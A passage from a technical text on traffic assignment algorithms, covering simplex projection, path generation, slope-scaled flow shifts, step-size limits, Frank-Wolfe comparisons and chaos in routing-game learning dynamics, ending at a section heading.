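The test in step 3 therefore succeeds for the first ρ coordinates and fails for the rest, so a program can stop at the first failure.

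Sorting takes on the order of n log n operations, and the other steps take on the order of n. If a user with demand d works with loads instead of shares, d replaces the 1 in step 2. *Solving Large Multicommodity Network Flow Problems on GPUs* (2025) uses this method and credits it to a 1974 paper by Held, Wolfe and Crowder. A full sort isn't necessary. *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities* (2019) describes a version that keeps the coordinates in a heap, a partly sorted structure, and needs about n + k log n operations if k coordinates lie above the threshold.

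For very long vectors, the hardware also affects speed. *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* (2026) timed a different projection algorithm and found no significant gain from parallel processing up to 10,000 coordinates. A graphics processor was consistently faster than a single processor thread only from 10 million coordinates. It can still be worth using for shorter vectors if the rest of the program already runs on it, because the data then doesn't need to be copied back and forth. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) projects blocks of a few hundred to a few thousand coordinates. It combines the sorting, summing and clipping into one graphics-processor program because, at that size, starting each operation and moving intermediate results took longer than the arithmetic.

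Traffic problems involve many projections of short vectors. In *A Faster Path-Based Algorithm for Traffic Assignment* (1994), Jayakrishnan, Tsai and colleagues put the usual number of used paths at 5 to 10 per origin-destination pair. Sorting ten numbers takes almost no time, so most of the computing time goes into finding the paths and adding up their costs.

### The threshold as a reference cost

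In a projected gradient step, the vector to project is q = p − αC. Writing λ for −τ/α turns the step into

new p_s = max(p_s + α(λ − C_s), 0)

So λ acts as a common reference cost. Paths that cost less than λ gain traffic, and paths that cost more lose it, in proportion to the difference. A path loses all its traffic if its cost is at least λ + p_s/α. An unused path receives traffic if it costs less than λ, even if another path costs less.

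If every path still carries traffic after the step, λ is the average of the path costs, not weighted by traffic. In the two-road example, an even split gives costs of 2 and 2.75, so λ is 2.375. With α = 0.2, road A gains 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075, as in the earlier calculation.

If some paths lose all their traffic, λ is the average cost of the m paths that keep some, plus the total share released by the others divided by mα. Suppose three paths have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and costs of 2, 2 and 7. With α = 0.1, subtracting the scaled costs gives (0.3, 0.1, −0.5). This is (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) with 0.4 subtracted from each coordinate. Subtracting the same amount from every coordinate doesn't change the projection, so the new shares are again (0.6, 0.4, 0). The reference cost λ is 2 + 0.2/(2 × 0.1) = 3, and the third path would have emptied at any cost of 5 or more. With α = 0.02 and the same costs,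 the third path would have kept about two thirds of its traffic.

### Adding paths as they are needed

So far the program has had a complete list of paths, but a city network has too many to list. On a square grid of 900 junctions, about 3 × 10¹⁶ paths lead from one corner to the opposite one, even if travellers never turn back. Almost all of them carry no traffic at equilibrium. Programs therefore keep a short list of working paths for each origin-destination pair and extend it as they go. Boyles and colleagues describe the general loop:

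1. Start with an empty list for every pair.
2. Take a pair, find its shortest path at current costs, and add the path if it isn't on the list.
3. Shift the pair's traffic among its working paths to bring them closer to equilibrium, and update the road costs.
4. After going through all the pairs, drop the paths that carry no traffic. Return to step 2 unless the relative gap is small enough.

Standard shortest-path algorithms work from junction to junction, so they don't need to list every path. They can also check whether a short list of paths is sufficient. Suppose the listed paths are in equilibrium among themselves, at a common cost m. If the shortest path in the whole network also has cost m, no unlisted path has a lower cost, and Wardrop's condition holds for every path. If the shortest path has a cost below m, it joins the list and takes traffic from the others. Paths that carry no traffic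 can be dropped safely because the search will find them again if they become the shortest.

The same search works for the other kinds of traveller. For a user who divides a demand, each road's length is the user's own marginal cost on that road. For a driver who draws a path at random, it is the road's expected cost when that driver uses it. In both cases a path's length is the sum of its roads' lengths, but these lengths can differ between users, so each user may need a separate search. *A path-based double projection method* (Panicucci, Pappalardo and Passacantando, 2007) combines path generation with a method that projects twice per iteration, for networks whose cost field has no potential.

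Memory use was long the main objection to methods that store paths. Jayakrishnan and colleagues answered that a search from one origin produces a tree, which needs only one number per junction to identify the previous junction on the way from the origin. Paths to different destinations then share storage for the roads they have in common. Total storage grows with the product of the numbers of origins, junctions and iterations. They reduced this further by storing only the changes between successive trees, since a junction's previous junction changed fewer than ten times in 100 iterations. They could then handle 5,000 junctions and 560,000 origin-destination pairs for 32 iterations on a workstation of the time.

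### Shifts scaled by the slope of the roads

Traffic-assignment programs often replace the Euclidean projection in step 3 with a different update. Let r be the cheapest working path of a pair, and let s be another path with flow h_s. If a flow Δ moves from s to r, the roads on both paths keep the same flow, as do the roads on neither. Flow falls by Δ on the roads that only s uses and rises by Δ on the roads that only r uses. The cost difference C_s − C_r therefore shrinks at the rate

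S_s = Σ c_e′(x_e), summed over roads on exactly one of the two paths

If the costs were straight lines, the two paths would cost the same after a shift of (C_s − C_r)/S_s. The update applies this shift to every path other than r:

- new h_s = max(0, h_s − α(C_s − C_r)/S_s)
- new h_r = d − the sum of the other new flows

The slopes already set the scale here, so α is just a multiplier, and Jayakrishnan and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. If S_s is zero, as it is on empty BPR roads with the usual exponent, the formula fails and the program needs a separate rule, such as moving the entire flow.

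Bertsekas and Gafni (1983), in *Projected Newton Methods and Optimization of Multicommodity Flows*, worked out these cost differences and sums of slopes for communication and road networks. Their full method also accounts for how shifts on different paths affect each other. They compare each path with the one that carries the most flow. Flow moves from that path to any lower-cost path, so the program has to limit the step to keep the flow on the most-used path from becoming negative. Jayakrishnan and colleagues compare with the lowest-cost path instead. Flow can then only move from the other paths to the lowest-cost one, so setting each negative flow to zero is enough.

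In the two-road example, suppose everyone starts on A, where the travel time is 3, while B's is 2.25. The slopes of the travel times are 2 and 1, so the shift is 0.75/3 = 0.25, which reaches the user equilibrium in one step. With several origin-destination pairs, a shift for one pair disturbs the others. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, one group of 5,000 vehicles and another of 10,000 each have a direct road and a three-road detour. The two detours share their middle road, and every road has a travel time of 10 + x/100 at flow x.

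| Pass | First group on direct road | Second group on direct road | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 4,250 | 8,187.5 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 4,703 | 8,073 | 0.00028 |
| Equilibrium | 4,733 | 8,067 | 0 |

In the second pass, the first group moves 750 vehicles to its detour, which exactly equalises the costs of its two paths. The second group then sends 1,812.5 vehicles over the shared road, so in the third pass the first group has to move 453 vehicles back.

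The set of feasible path flows is a product of simplices, so projecting onto it needs only a short sort for each origin-destination pair. Boyles and colleagues justify the change of update by calling this projection "not particularly easy", which seems too pessimistic. The better reason for the slope-scaled update is that it gives every path its own step length. With the usual exponent, the travel time on a BPR road rises eight times as steeply at twice capacity as at capacity, so a step size that suits uncongested roads can be far too large for congested ones.

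For two paths, the Euclidean step and the slope-scaled shift differ only in length. A Euclidean step with step size α moves α(C_s − C_r)/2 from the higher-cost path to the lower-cost one, provided the higher-cost path has that much traffic. It matches the slope-scaled shift when α = 2/S_s. With three paths, the steps can also differ in direction. If the cost of each of three separate roads rises by 10 per unit of traffic, then S_s = 20 and the matching Euclidean step size is 0.1.

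| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cost before | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Share after Euclidean step | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Cost after Euclidean step | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Share after slope-scaled shifts | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| Cost after slope-scaled shifts | 3.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

Road 2's travel time is below the average but not the lowest, so road 2 gains traffic under the Euclidean step and loses it under the slope-scaled shifts. The slope-scaled shifts overshoot because each is sized to equalize travel times on road 1 and one other road, but road 1 receives both shifts. The Euclidean step reaches equilibrium in one iteration only because all three slopes are equal and α happens to be their reciprocal.

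Dividing each path's cost by its slope and then projecting as usual doesn't give a program the benefits of both, because the step can move the shares away from equilibrium. At the user equilibrium of the two-road example, both costs are 2.5. Dividing by the slopes changes them to 1.25 and 2.5, and a step with α = 0.2 then moves the shares to (0.875, 0.125). Gafni and Bertsekas (1984), in *Two-Metric Projection Methods for Constrained Optimization*, warn that a step can fail to improve the objective when the gradient's scaling doesn't match the projection's distance, unless the program chooses the scaling carefully. The slope-scaled update avoids this problem by scaling cost differences, which are zero between used paths at equilibrium.

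Another option is to use the slopes in the projection's distance too. With a positive weight w_s for each path, the step becomes

new p_s = max(p_s + α(λ − C_s)/w_s, 0)

and a program can still find λ by sorting. At an even split on the two roads, with the slopes 2 and 1 as weights and α = 1, λ is 2.5 and the step goes straight to the equilibrium. When paths share roads, one weight per path can't represent all the interactions. In Gafni and Bertsekas's tests on a small network, a version that made only one such diagonally scaled step per iteration did almost as well at first as versions that accounted for the interactions, but slowed down near the optimum. Under heavy load with queueing costs, it ended about 0.3% above the best total cost.

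For users who divide a demand, the update must use own marginal costs instead of path costs, and each road's slope becomes 2c_e′(X_e) + x_{i,e}c_e″(X_e), the weight from the convexity argument. In the earlier example, where two users each have 3/8 on A and 1/8 on B, the own marginal costs are 3.25 and 2.625 and the weights are 4 and 2. The shift from A to B is 0.625/6, which reduces a user's load on A to 13/48, their best response. A driver who draws one path at random has no such slope, because the driver's own probabilities don't affect the expected path costs that the driver compares. The driver's best response is to put all the probability on the path with the lowest expected cost, however small the difference.

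### Running times

Published timings for the slope-scaled method mostly compare it with Frank-Wolfe, an older method that stores only road flows and shifts the same fraction of all traffic onto the current shortest paths. Jayakrishnan and colleagues ran both in 1994 on a Sun workstation with 64 megabytes of memory, using random grid networks with BPR costs. They recorded the Beckmann potential after ten iterations of the slope-scaled method, then measured how long Frank-Wolfe took to reach the same value.

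| Junctions | Origin-destination pairs | Path-based, 10 iterations | Frank-Wolfe iterations | Frank-Wolfe time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 12 | 0.28 s | 390 | 7.35 s | 26 |
| 225 | 756 | 10.5 s | 1,611 | 627 s | 60 |
| 400 | 2,450 | 39.0 s | 537 | 617 s | 16 |
| 625 | 6,006 | 112 s | 156 | 424 s | 3.8 |
| 900 | 12,432 | 272 s | 123 | 695 s | 2.6 |

The path-based method's advantage over Frank-Wolfe shrinks quickly on larger networks. Jayakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the work of adding up flows, costs and slopes along each path. They propose faster ways to do most of this work, but the program they timed used only one of them. This work explains only part of the decline, because between 225 and 900 junctions the time per path-based iteration, relative to a Frank-Wolfe iteration, less than doubled, while the number of Frank-Wolfe iterations fell by a factor of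 13. The larger runs probably stopped further from equilibrium, where Frank-Wolfe still makes good progress. In the last two iterations of the path-based method, the potential fell by 0.08% with 900 junctions, against 0.008% with 225. A comparison at equal relative gaps might therefore have favoured the path-based method more on the large networks.

Another test used a road network of Anaheim, California, with 416 junctions and 1,406 origin-destination pairs. At demand levels from half to twice the estimated level, Frank-Wolfe needed more than 10 to 15 iterations to match the result the path-based method reached in one to three.

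In 2010, Kumar and Peeta's *A Slope-Based Multi-Path Flow Update Algorithm* proposed a method that moves flow from paths with above-average costs for their origin-destination pair to paths with below-average costs. This lowers the costs of the first group toward the average and raises the costs of the second to a common level that keeps demand constant. The amount of flow shifted on each path depends on that path's slope. Kumar and Peeta compared their method with one by Florian and colleagues that also moves flow from above-average to below-average paths, but uses one step size for all of a pair's paths.

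The test networks were Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 576 origin-destination pairs, and the Borman Corridor in Indiana, with 197 junctions and 1,849 pairs. Both programs ran in Matlab on a 3 GHz desktop, with a target of 10⁻⁵ for the average excess cost. Kumar and Peeta's plots cover less than a minute of computing for Sioux Falls and up to two minutes for the Borman Corridor. Florian and colleagues' method was efficient down to an average excess cost of about 10⁻³, below which the slope-based method was much faster. Kumar and Peeta chose multipliers of 1.5 and 1.8 by trying several values on the same two networks, which favours their method somewhat, but it was also faster with a multiplier of 1.

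Tan, Du and Yu (2020), in *A multiple-path gradient projection method*, found that an update based on many paths at once outperformed the original gradient projection update on a network of Winnipeg, by a margin that grew with the number of paths. However, they were solving for a different equilibrium, in which travellers misjudge path costs at random and every listed path carries some traffic.

These timings are now mainly of historical interest, because computers and the competing methods have changed. Newer algorithms store one loop-free set of roads per origin instead of separate paths, which saves a lot of memory. According to Boyles and colleagues, one of them, Algorithm B, still uses the slope-scaled shift but applies it between the longest and shortest routes to a junction within such a set. Methods based on road flows also remain in use. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Congestion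 Patterns under High Electric Vehicle Penetration*, used a refined version of Frank-Wolfe to compute equilibria for ten US cities. Their congestion measures, such as average travel time and the ratio of flow to capacity, don't require path shares, but a navigation app that has to recommend a path to each user does.

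## The step size, from small corrections to full best responses

The step size α sets how much traffic moves in response to a given cost difference. Take negligible travellers on the two roads, with a share x on road A. The roads then cost 1 + 2x and 3.25 − x, a difference of 3(x − 0.75), and a projected step moves half of α times that difference from one road to the other. The new share on A is

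x − 1.5α(x − 0.75)

or 0 if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. Unless the projection cuts it off, a step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − 1.5α. These runs start with everyone on road B:

| α | Multiplier | A's share after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.719 |
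| 4/3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8/3 or more | −3 or less | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Below α = 2/3, the share approaches equilibrium from one side. Above 2/3, each step overshoots, but the error still shrinks as long as α is below 4/3. *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions* (2025) finds the same short-step and long-step regimes for gradient steps on smooth convex functions in general.

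When α is exactly 4/3, the error changes sign at each step without shrinking, so every share between 0.5 and 1 except the equilibrium is part of a two-step cycle. With a larger α, errors grow until the projection limits them. For example, a run with α = 2 that starts at 0.74, close to the equilibrium, moves to 0.77, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.59, and then alternates between 1 and 0.25.

### The guaranteed limit and the exact one

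If the cost field is the gradient of a convex potential and has Lipschitz constant L, repeated projected steps converge for any fixed step size α below 2/L, because each step lowers the potential. On the two roads, L is the steeper slope, 2, so this standard guarantee covers step sizes below 1, although the exact limit for convergence is 4/3.

The guaranteed limit is lower than the exact one for two reasons. First, L = 2 describes what happens when traffic on A grows and traffic on B stays the same, which can't happen when demand is fixed. When a share δ moves from B to A, the shares change by (δ, −δ) and the costs by (2δ, −δ). The ratio of these vectors' lengths is √2.5, or about 1.58, which would give a limit of 1.26. Second, the projection ignores any amount common to both costs. The cost change (2δ, −δ) is the sum of a common part, (0.5δ, 0.5δ), and a difference, (1.5δ, −1.5δ). Only the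 difference affects the step, so the relevant ratio is 1.5, and the limit is 2/1.5 = 4/3. If both roads had the same slope, the guaranteed and exact limits would be equal, so no rule based on L alone can guarantee a limit above 2/L.

A step size close to the limit still converges, but slowly. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2017), in *Exact Worst-Case Convergence Rates of the Proximal Gradient Method*, cover projected steps as a special case. They show that the same fixed step size is best in the worst case whether one measures the objective, the distance to the optimum or the size of the gradient. If the curvature of the potential lies between μ and L, that step size is 2/(L + μ). For two parallel roads with linear costs, μ and L are the two slopes, and this step size, here 2/3, reaches equilibrium in one step. *Linear Convergence of the Proximal Gradient Method for Composite Optimization*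 (2024) replaces strong convexity with a weaker growth condition and obtains a best worst-case step size of √3/L. On the two roads that is 0.87, and each step multiplies the error by −0.3.

### Demand, slopes and units

With demand d, a change in a path share moves d times as much traffic. For parallel roads, L is therefore d times the steepest slope, and doubling the demand on the two roads halves the exact limit to 2/3. If a program updates flows instead of shares, L does not include the factor d. On longer paths, the slopes of the roads add up.

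The right step size also depends on the units of travel time, so a value from one published experiment is of little use on another network. If a program switches from minutes to seconds, every cost and slope grows by a factor of 60, and α must shrink by the same factor to produce the same steps. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) points out the same property in multiplicative updates, where only the product of step size and travel time affects the run.

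With BPR costs, L grows faster than demand because the slopes also rise. In the earlier example from Boyles and colleagues, 7,000 vehicles choose between a 20-minute route and a 10-minute route with half the capacity. With travel times in minutes and the usual parameters, steps near equilibrium converge for α below about 0.043. If demand doubles, that limit falls to 0.0047, about a ninth of its former value.

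The guarantee has to cover the whole simplex, including the corner where all 7,000 vehicles take the short route. The slope there is steep, with L about 615, so 2/L is only 0.0033, a thirteenth of the limit near equilibrium. A run from that corner with α = 0.03 still converges. The short route's share goes from 1 to 0, then to 0.44, 0.53 and 0.51, close to the equilibrium value of 0.518. The projection keeps the huge first correction within bounds, and the later steps occur where the slopes are moderate. Such convergence can't be relied on in general, since a large step may also lead to a cycle.

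### Very large steps are best responses

As α grows, the costs dominate the current shares in p − αC, and the projection moves towards the corner of the cheapest path. The threshold formula gives the exact point at which it arrives. If path r receives everything, the threshold must be p_r − αC_r − 1, and no other path may exceed it. This holds when

α(C_s − C_r) ≥ 1 + p_s − p_r for every other path s

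The right-hand side is never more than 2, so if the cheapest path costs g less than the next cheapest, any α of at least 2/g puts all the traffic on the cheapest path. When everyone is on road A, road B is cheaper by 0.75, so 2/g is 8/3, the value in the last row of the table.

Gupta, Mortagy and Pokutta (2020), in *A Unifying Perspective on Descent Directions for Constrained Minimization and Switching Criteria*, prove this for any polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Their sufficient step size is the squared diameter divided by the cost advantage of the cheapest corners, which on a simplex is again 2/g. If several paths tie for cheapest, the step tends to the nearest division of traffic that uses only those paths. A projected step of any length therefore leaves an equilibrium unchanged, whereas a program that sends everyone down one of the tied paths would destroy it.

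Before it reaches the corner, a long step is already close to a best response in terms of cost. Let z be the new shares and v the corner of the cheapest path. The obtuse-angle inequality gives

αC·(z − v) ≤ (p − z)·(z − v) ≤ ‖p − v‖²/4 ≤ 1/2

so at the old costs, the new shares cost on average at most 1/(2α) more than the cheapest path. Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, uses a similar bound to compare the difficulty of the two operations. Woodstock shows that one projection of a large multiple of −C is enough to find a cheapest corner, but doesn't recommend this in practice, since a direct search for the cheapest path is usually faster.

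A fixed step size α can act as a best response far from equilibrium and as a small correction near it. When all the traffic is on B, the cost of A is lower by 2.25, and a step size of 0.89 moves everyone to A. When A's share is 0.74, the difference is only 0.03, and moving the remaining traffic to A would take a step size above 17.

When a user divides a demand among paths, a very large step goes to a corner, where the whole demand is on the path with the lowest own marginal cost. This usually isn't a best response, because that marginal cost rises as load moves onto the path, and the user would normally do better to stop part of the way there. The corner is a true best response for a driver who draws one path at random.

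### Averaging the best responses

Unmodified best responses send the entire population back and forth between the two roads. Frank-Wolfe and the method of successive averages keep the best response as a target but move only part of the way. With v as the target and γ as a weight between 0 and 1, *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) writes the update as a weighted average:

new p = (1 − γ)p + γv

This step needs no projection, because an average of two feasible divisions is feasible. Frank-Wolfe programs for traffic usually set γ to the value that minimises the Beckmann potential along the line from p to v. The method of successive averages sets γ = 1/k at step k without evaluating the potential.

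With γ = 1/k, A's share after k steps is the fraction of the k targets that chose A. From a start with everyone on B, the first four shares are 1, 0.5, 0.667 and 0.75. The roads then tie, and if the program breaks the tie in favour of A, the next four shares are 0.8, 0.667, 0.714 and 0.75. Convergence is reliable but slow. The error after k steps is never more than 0.75/k, because a single new target can't change the average by more than that once it is near equilibrium.

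Choosing γ by a line search solves the two-road problem in one step, but the method slows down when some paths should end up empty. Moving towards a target multiplies the share of every other path by 1 − γ, which empties a path only if γ = 1. Suppose we add a third road C, which has a constant travel time of 4 and is empty at equilibrium, and start with 40% of traffic on A, 40% on B and 20% on C. Frank-Wolfe with an exact line search reduces C's share to 2.3%, 1.8%, 1.5% and 1.4% in the first four steps, as the target alternates between A and B and γ gets smaller. One projected step with α = 0.4 empties C.

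Gupta and colleagues describe this as zigzagging towards the face of the polytope that contains the optimum, and note that it limits Frank-Wolfe to an error of order 1/t after t steps. Variants with "away steps", which move weight off bad corners, avoid the slowdown. Gupta and colleagues propose a hybrid that takes a Frank-Wolfe step when the target lies in a good downhill direction and a projected step otherwise. On a flow problem from video analysis, the hybrid needed less than a tenth as many iterations as three Frank-Wolfe variants, and slightly more iterations than projected gradient steps. It took much less computing time than the projected steps because projecting onto that flow polytope is slow. For path shares, where the projection is a short sort, the hybrid can save less time.

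*The Iterates of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm May Not Converge* (2022) shows that the objective can approach its minimum while the iterates keep moving, which can be a problem for anyone who needs path shares. The rule for moving traffic can also determine which of several equilibria a run reaches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem*, tested discrete models of how travellers change routes from one day to the next. In their experiments, both the projection model and the best-response model left empty some routes that the most likely equilibrium would use.

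### Updating users in turn or all at once

When several users respond at once, each corrects the whole imbalance as if nobody else would move. For example, if the two drivers with a weight of 1/2 each are both on road A and both switch, they both end up on B and want to switch back. If they move in turn, the first switches to B, the second stays on A, and neither has a reason to move again.

The same thing happens with divided demands. Let four users each divide a demand of 1/4 over the two roads. If the other three put a load S on road A, a user's best response is to put 5/12 − S/2 there, within the limits of 0 and 1/4. From a start with everything on B, the total load on A develops as follows:

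| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| In turn | 0.75 | 0.698 | 0.674 | 0.666 |

The equilibrium load is 0.667. With linear road costs, the users share a potential. When they respond one at a time, each best response minimises the potential over that user's own choices, so the potential never rises. When they respond simultaneously, their combined correction is too large, and the problem gets worse as users join. Smaller steps solve this, and the steps need to shrink as users join because L grows with the number of users.

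Updating users in turn also has drawbacks. The program must update the road costs after every user, the order of users affects the intermediate results, and separate processors can't simply handle different users at the same time. Programs for large networks often compromise by updating one origin-destination pair after another, as in the slope-scaled method.

### Two-step cycles and chaos

On two roads with linear costs, too large a step can at worst produce a two-step cycle. The update maps the old share to the new one with constant slope 1 − 1.5α between the cut-offs. If the slope is positive or zero, this map never decreases, so the shares move in one direction and converge. If the slope is negative, the map never increases, and applying it twice gives a map that never decreases. The shares at even steps therefore converge, as do those at odd steps. If the two limits are equal, the run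 converges to equilibrium, and otherwise it approaches a two-step cycle.

The result extends to any network with linear road costs if a program updates all path flows at once. The path costs are then Mh + m for a symmetric matrix M. For two successive flow vectors h and h′, define

E(h, h′) = ½‖h′ − h‖² + α(h′·Mh + m·(h + h′))

Let h″ be the flows one step later. The projection chooses h″ to minimise ½‖z − h′‖² + α(Mh′ + m)·z over all feasible z. Comparing the value at h″ with the value at h gives

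E(h′, h″) ≤ E(h, h′) − ½‖h″ − h‖²

Since E is bounded below, the flows two steps apart must get closer and closer together, and no cycle can be longer than two steps, whatever the step size.

Multiplicative updates behave very differently on the same roads. The update from the section on fixed points becomes

new x = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(3α(x − 0.75)))

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) study this map in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, with a in place of 3α and b in place of the equilibrium share 0.75. The equilibrium is stable up to a = 2/(b(1 − b)), which here means α = 3.56. Beyond that point, almost every run settles into a two-step cycle if the equilibrium is an even split, but if it is uneven, a large enough a always produces chaos. Because a is proportional to demand, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable at any fixed learning rate, however small.

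The proof shows that the map has a cycle of length three. In the running example with α = 6.5, if road B starts with a share of 0.075, its next three shares are 0.711, 0.0003 and 0.038. The first is above the starting value and the third is below it, which for a continuous map of an interval implies that a three-step cycle exists. Theorems of Sharkovsky and of Li and Yorke then imply that the map has cycles of every length, and that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but always separate again. This behavior is called Li–Yorke chaos. Most starting points may still lead to a regular cycle, so a typical run need not look random.

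The difference comes from the edges of the simplex. The projected update responds to the cost difference regardless of the share, but a multiplicative update changes a tiny share only slightly in absolute terms, even when the cost difference is large. When a is above 4, the multiplicative map therefore rises near both ends and falls in the middle, and this folding makes long cycles possible.

In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) extend the result to a family of learning rules. Each rule chooses the share that minimises the total of all past costs plus a penalty, and an entropy penalty gives the multiplicative update. Their proofs require the penalty to become infinitely steep as the share approaches zero or one, which excludes the squared Euclidean distance. They also find a rule for which a stable equilibrium and chaos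 coexist, so testing only small disturbances around the equilibrium would miss the chaos.

In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) find a similar coexistence when travellers also remember the risk of a rare disruption on one road. According to their survey of related work, chaos persists when travellers have different or self-adjusting learning rates, but gradually forgetting past costs can prevent it.

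All this is a reason to choose a smaller step in a computer program, but in a model of commuters the step size describes how fast people actually adjust. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjust much faster than the rates that learning theory recommends.

### What time averages preserve

Even when a multiplicative run is chaotic, its average share converges to the equilibrium b. Each step adds a(x − b) to the logarithm of (1 − x)/x, where x is the current share. After n steps, the logarithm has changed by a times the sum of the deviations from b. Chotibut and colleagues show that the shares stay away from 0 and 1, so the logarithm stays bounded, and so does the sum. The average deviation is this sum divided by n, so it tends to zero as n grows.

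With projected steps, the average share no longer tends to 0.75 once the projection cuts them off, because the part of the correction beyond the edge of the simplex is lost. With α = 2, the run alternates between 1 and 0.25, so the average is 0.625. With α of 8/3 or more, the average is 0.5. A program can fix this by storing the running total of all corrections unprojected, and projecting it only to compute the current shares. The total stays bounded because the costs reverse the direction of the corrections whenever it goes too far, so the average share again tends to 0.75.

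Daily costs can exceed the equilibrium cost even when the average flows are correct. If everyone alternates between A and B, each person's cost alternates between 3 and 3.25, averaging 3.125, compared with 2.5 at equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues prove that on two identical roads with costs proportional to flow, the average cost can come arbitrarily close to twice the optimum as demand grows, even though the average flows are exactly right.

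*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs routing-type games in which average costs are even more misleading. Every player's average cost quickly becomes as low as that of the best single choice in hindsight, yet in every round all players take an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do.

### Curved costs

The limit of two steps per cycle depends on linear costs. Let road A cost x² and road B a constant 0.3875, and set α = 4. The update is

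new x = x − 2(x² − 0.3875)

The map's slope, 1 − 4x, is positive below x = 0.25 and negative above, so the map is no longer monotone. Starting from 0.90, the share on A moves to 0.055, 0.824 and 0.241, then returns to 0.90. These values all lie between 0 and 1, so the projection doesn't change them. The product of the four slopes along the cycle is about 0.18, which is below 1, so nearby runs converge to the cycle.

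Steeper cost curves can produce a three-step cycle. If road A costs x⁴ and road B costs 0.3, the same α takes A's share from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.941, and then below zero, where the projection returns it to 0. Because the update is a continuous map, this cycle implies Li–Yorke chaos for projected steps as well. The chaos would be hard to see in practice, because any run in which A's share exceeds 0.94 lands exactly on the three-step cycle. Both examples use step sizes well above the guaranteed limit, which is 1 for the first pair of roads and 0.5 for the second.

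### Fixed, shrinking and self-adjusting steps

A fixed step below the limit is usually the fastest simple choice, as the number of steps needed to get within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium on the two roads shows:

| Method, starting with everyone on B | Steps |
|---|---|
| Projected steps, α = 0.4 | 15 |
| Projected steps, α = 1/k at step k | about 2,700 |
| Successive averages of best responses, γ = 1/k | up to 750,000 for a guarantee |

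The drawback is that someone has to find the right value. Tan and colleagues chose 0.05 for their Winnipeg tests by trial and error, and the running times don't include that search.

Shrinking steps avoid this problem because they eventually fall below the limit, whatever it is. But if they shrink so fast that their sum is finite, a run can stall before it reaches equilibrium. Projection never lengthens a move, so the shares can travel at most the sum of the step sizes times the largest length of the cost vector. On the two roads, suppose α starts at 0.4 and halves at every step, for a total of 0.8. If everyone starts on B, the share on A converges to about 0.597, where road B still costs 0.46 more than A.

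The usual conditions are therefore that the steps tend to zero and their sum is infinite, as with the sequence 1/k. Tan and colleagues list sequences that shrink more slowly, such as k^(−2/3), or one step of 1, two of 1/2, three of 1/3 and so on, but report that these bring only minor improvements. If demand rises as fast as the learning rate falls, their product stays constant, and Chotibut and colleagues show that multiplicative updates can then remain chaotic forever despite the shrinking steps.

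Whether averaging works with a fixed weight depends on the target. A best response jumps from one road to the other at equilibrium, so with a fixed γ of 0.1 the share on A keeps oscillating within about 0.1 of the equilibrium. In logit models, where travellers misjudge costs at random, the target changes smoothly. For these models, Bagchi and Boyles (2026) prove in *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping* that averaging with a small fixed weight s multiplies the error by about 1 − s per step near equilibrium. They use this result to design a rule that first brings the run close to equilibrium and then holds the weight constant.

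Self-adjusting rules set the step size according to the run's progress. Tan and colleagues tested two of them on the Winnipeg network, again for an equilibrium in which travelers misjudge costs. Self-regulated averaging uses the step 1/β and raises β by 1.9 when the latest change in the solution is larger than the previous one, and by 0.01 when it is smaller. The self-adaptive Armijo rule tries a step, multiplies it by 0.7 until the objective falls by enough, and doubles the next trial step if the objective fell by well over the required amount.

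Tan and colleagues found that the Armijo rule gave steady linear convergence for both the original path-based method and their multiple-path version. Self-regulated averaging did poorly, especially with the original method. They explain that frequent projections early in the run stopped the changes from shrinking, so self-regulated averaging cut the step to almost nothing and could not raise it again. The Armijo rule can recover from a bad start because it can increase the step.

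The Armijo rule needs an objective to check, so it doesn't apply directly to a cost field without a potential. A program can instead estimate L locally by comparing the change in costs with the change in shares. In the first run of the table, the step from 0 to 0.45 changes the costs by 1.58 times as much as the shares, which matches the earlier calculation and suggests a limit of 1.26. Thong, Gibali and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Dynamic User Equilibrium on Large-Scale Networks Without Knowing Global Parameters*, adapt the step during the run for models in which travellers also choose when to leave. Travel times in these models come from a traffic simulation, so there is no formula for L. Their method still requires a finite L and delays that satisfy a weak form of monotonicity, and they acknowledge that such assumptions are practically impossible to verify for a simulation.

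## Convergence when each traveller is negligibly small

Repeated projected steps converge to a user equilibrium if the step size is small enough and each road's cost depends only on that road's flow and never falls as the flow grows. The proof uses the Beckmann potential Φ, whose gradient is the vector of path costs. To keep the formulas short, we assume every origin-destination pair has a demand of 1, so path shares equal path flows.

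### Each step lowers the potential

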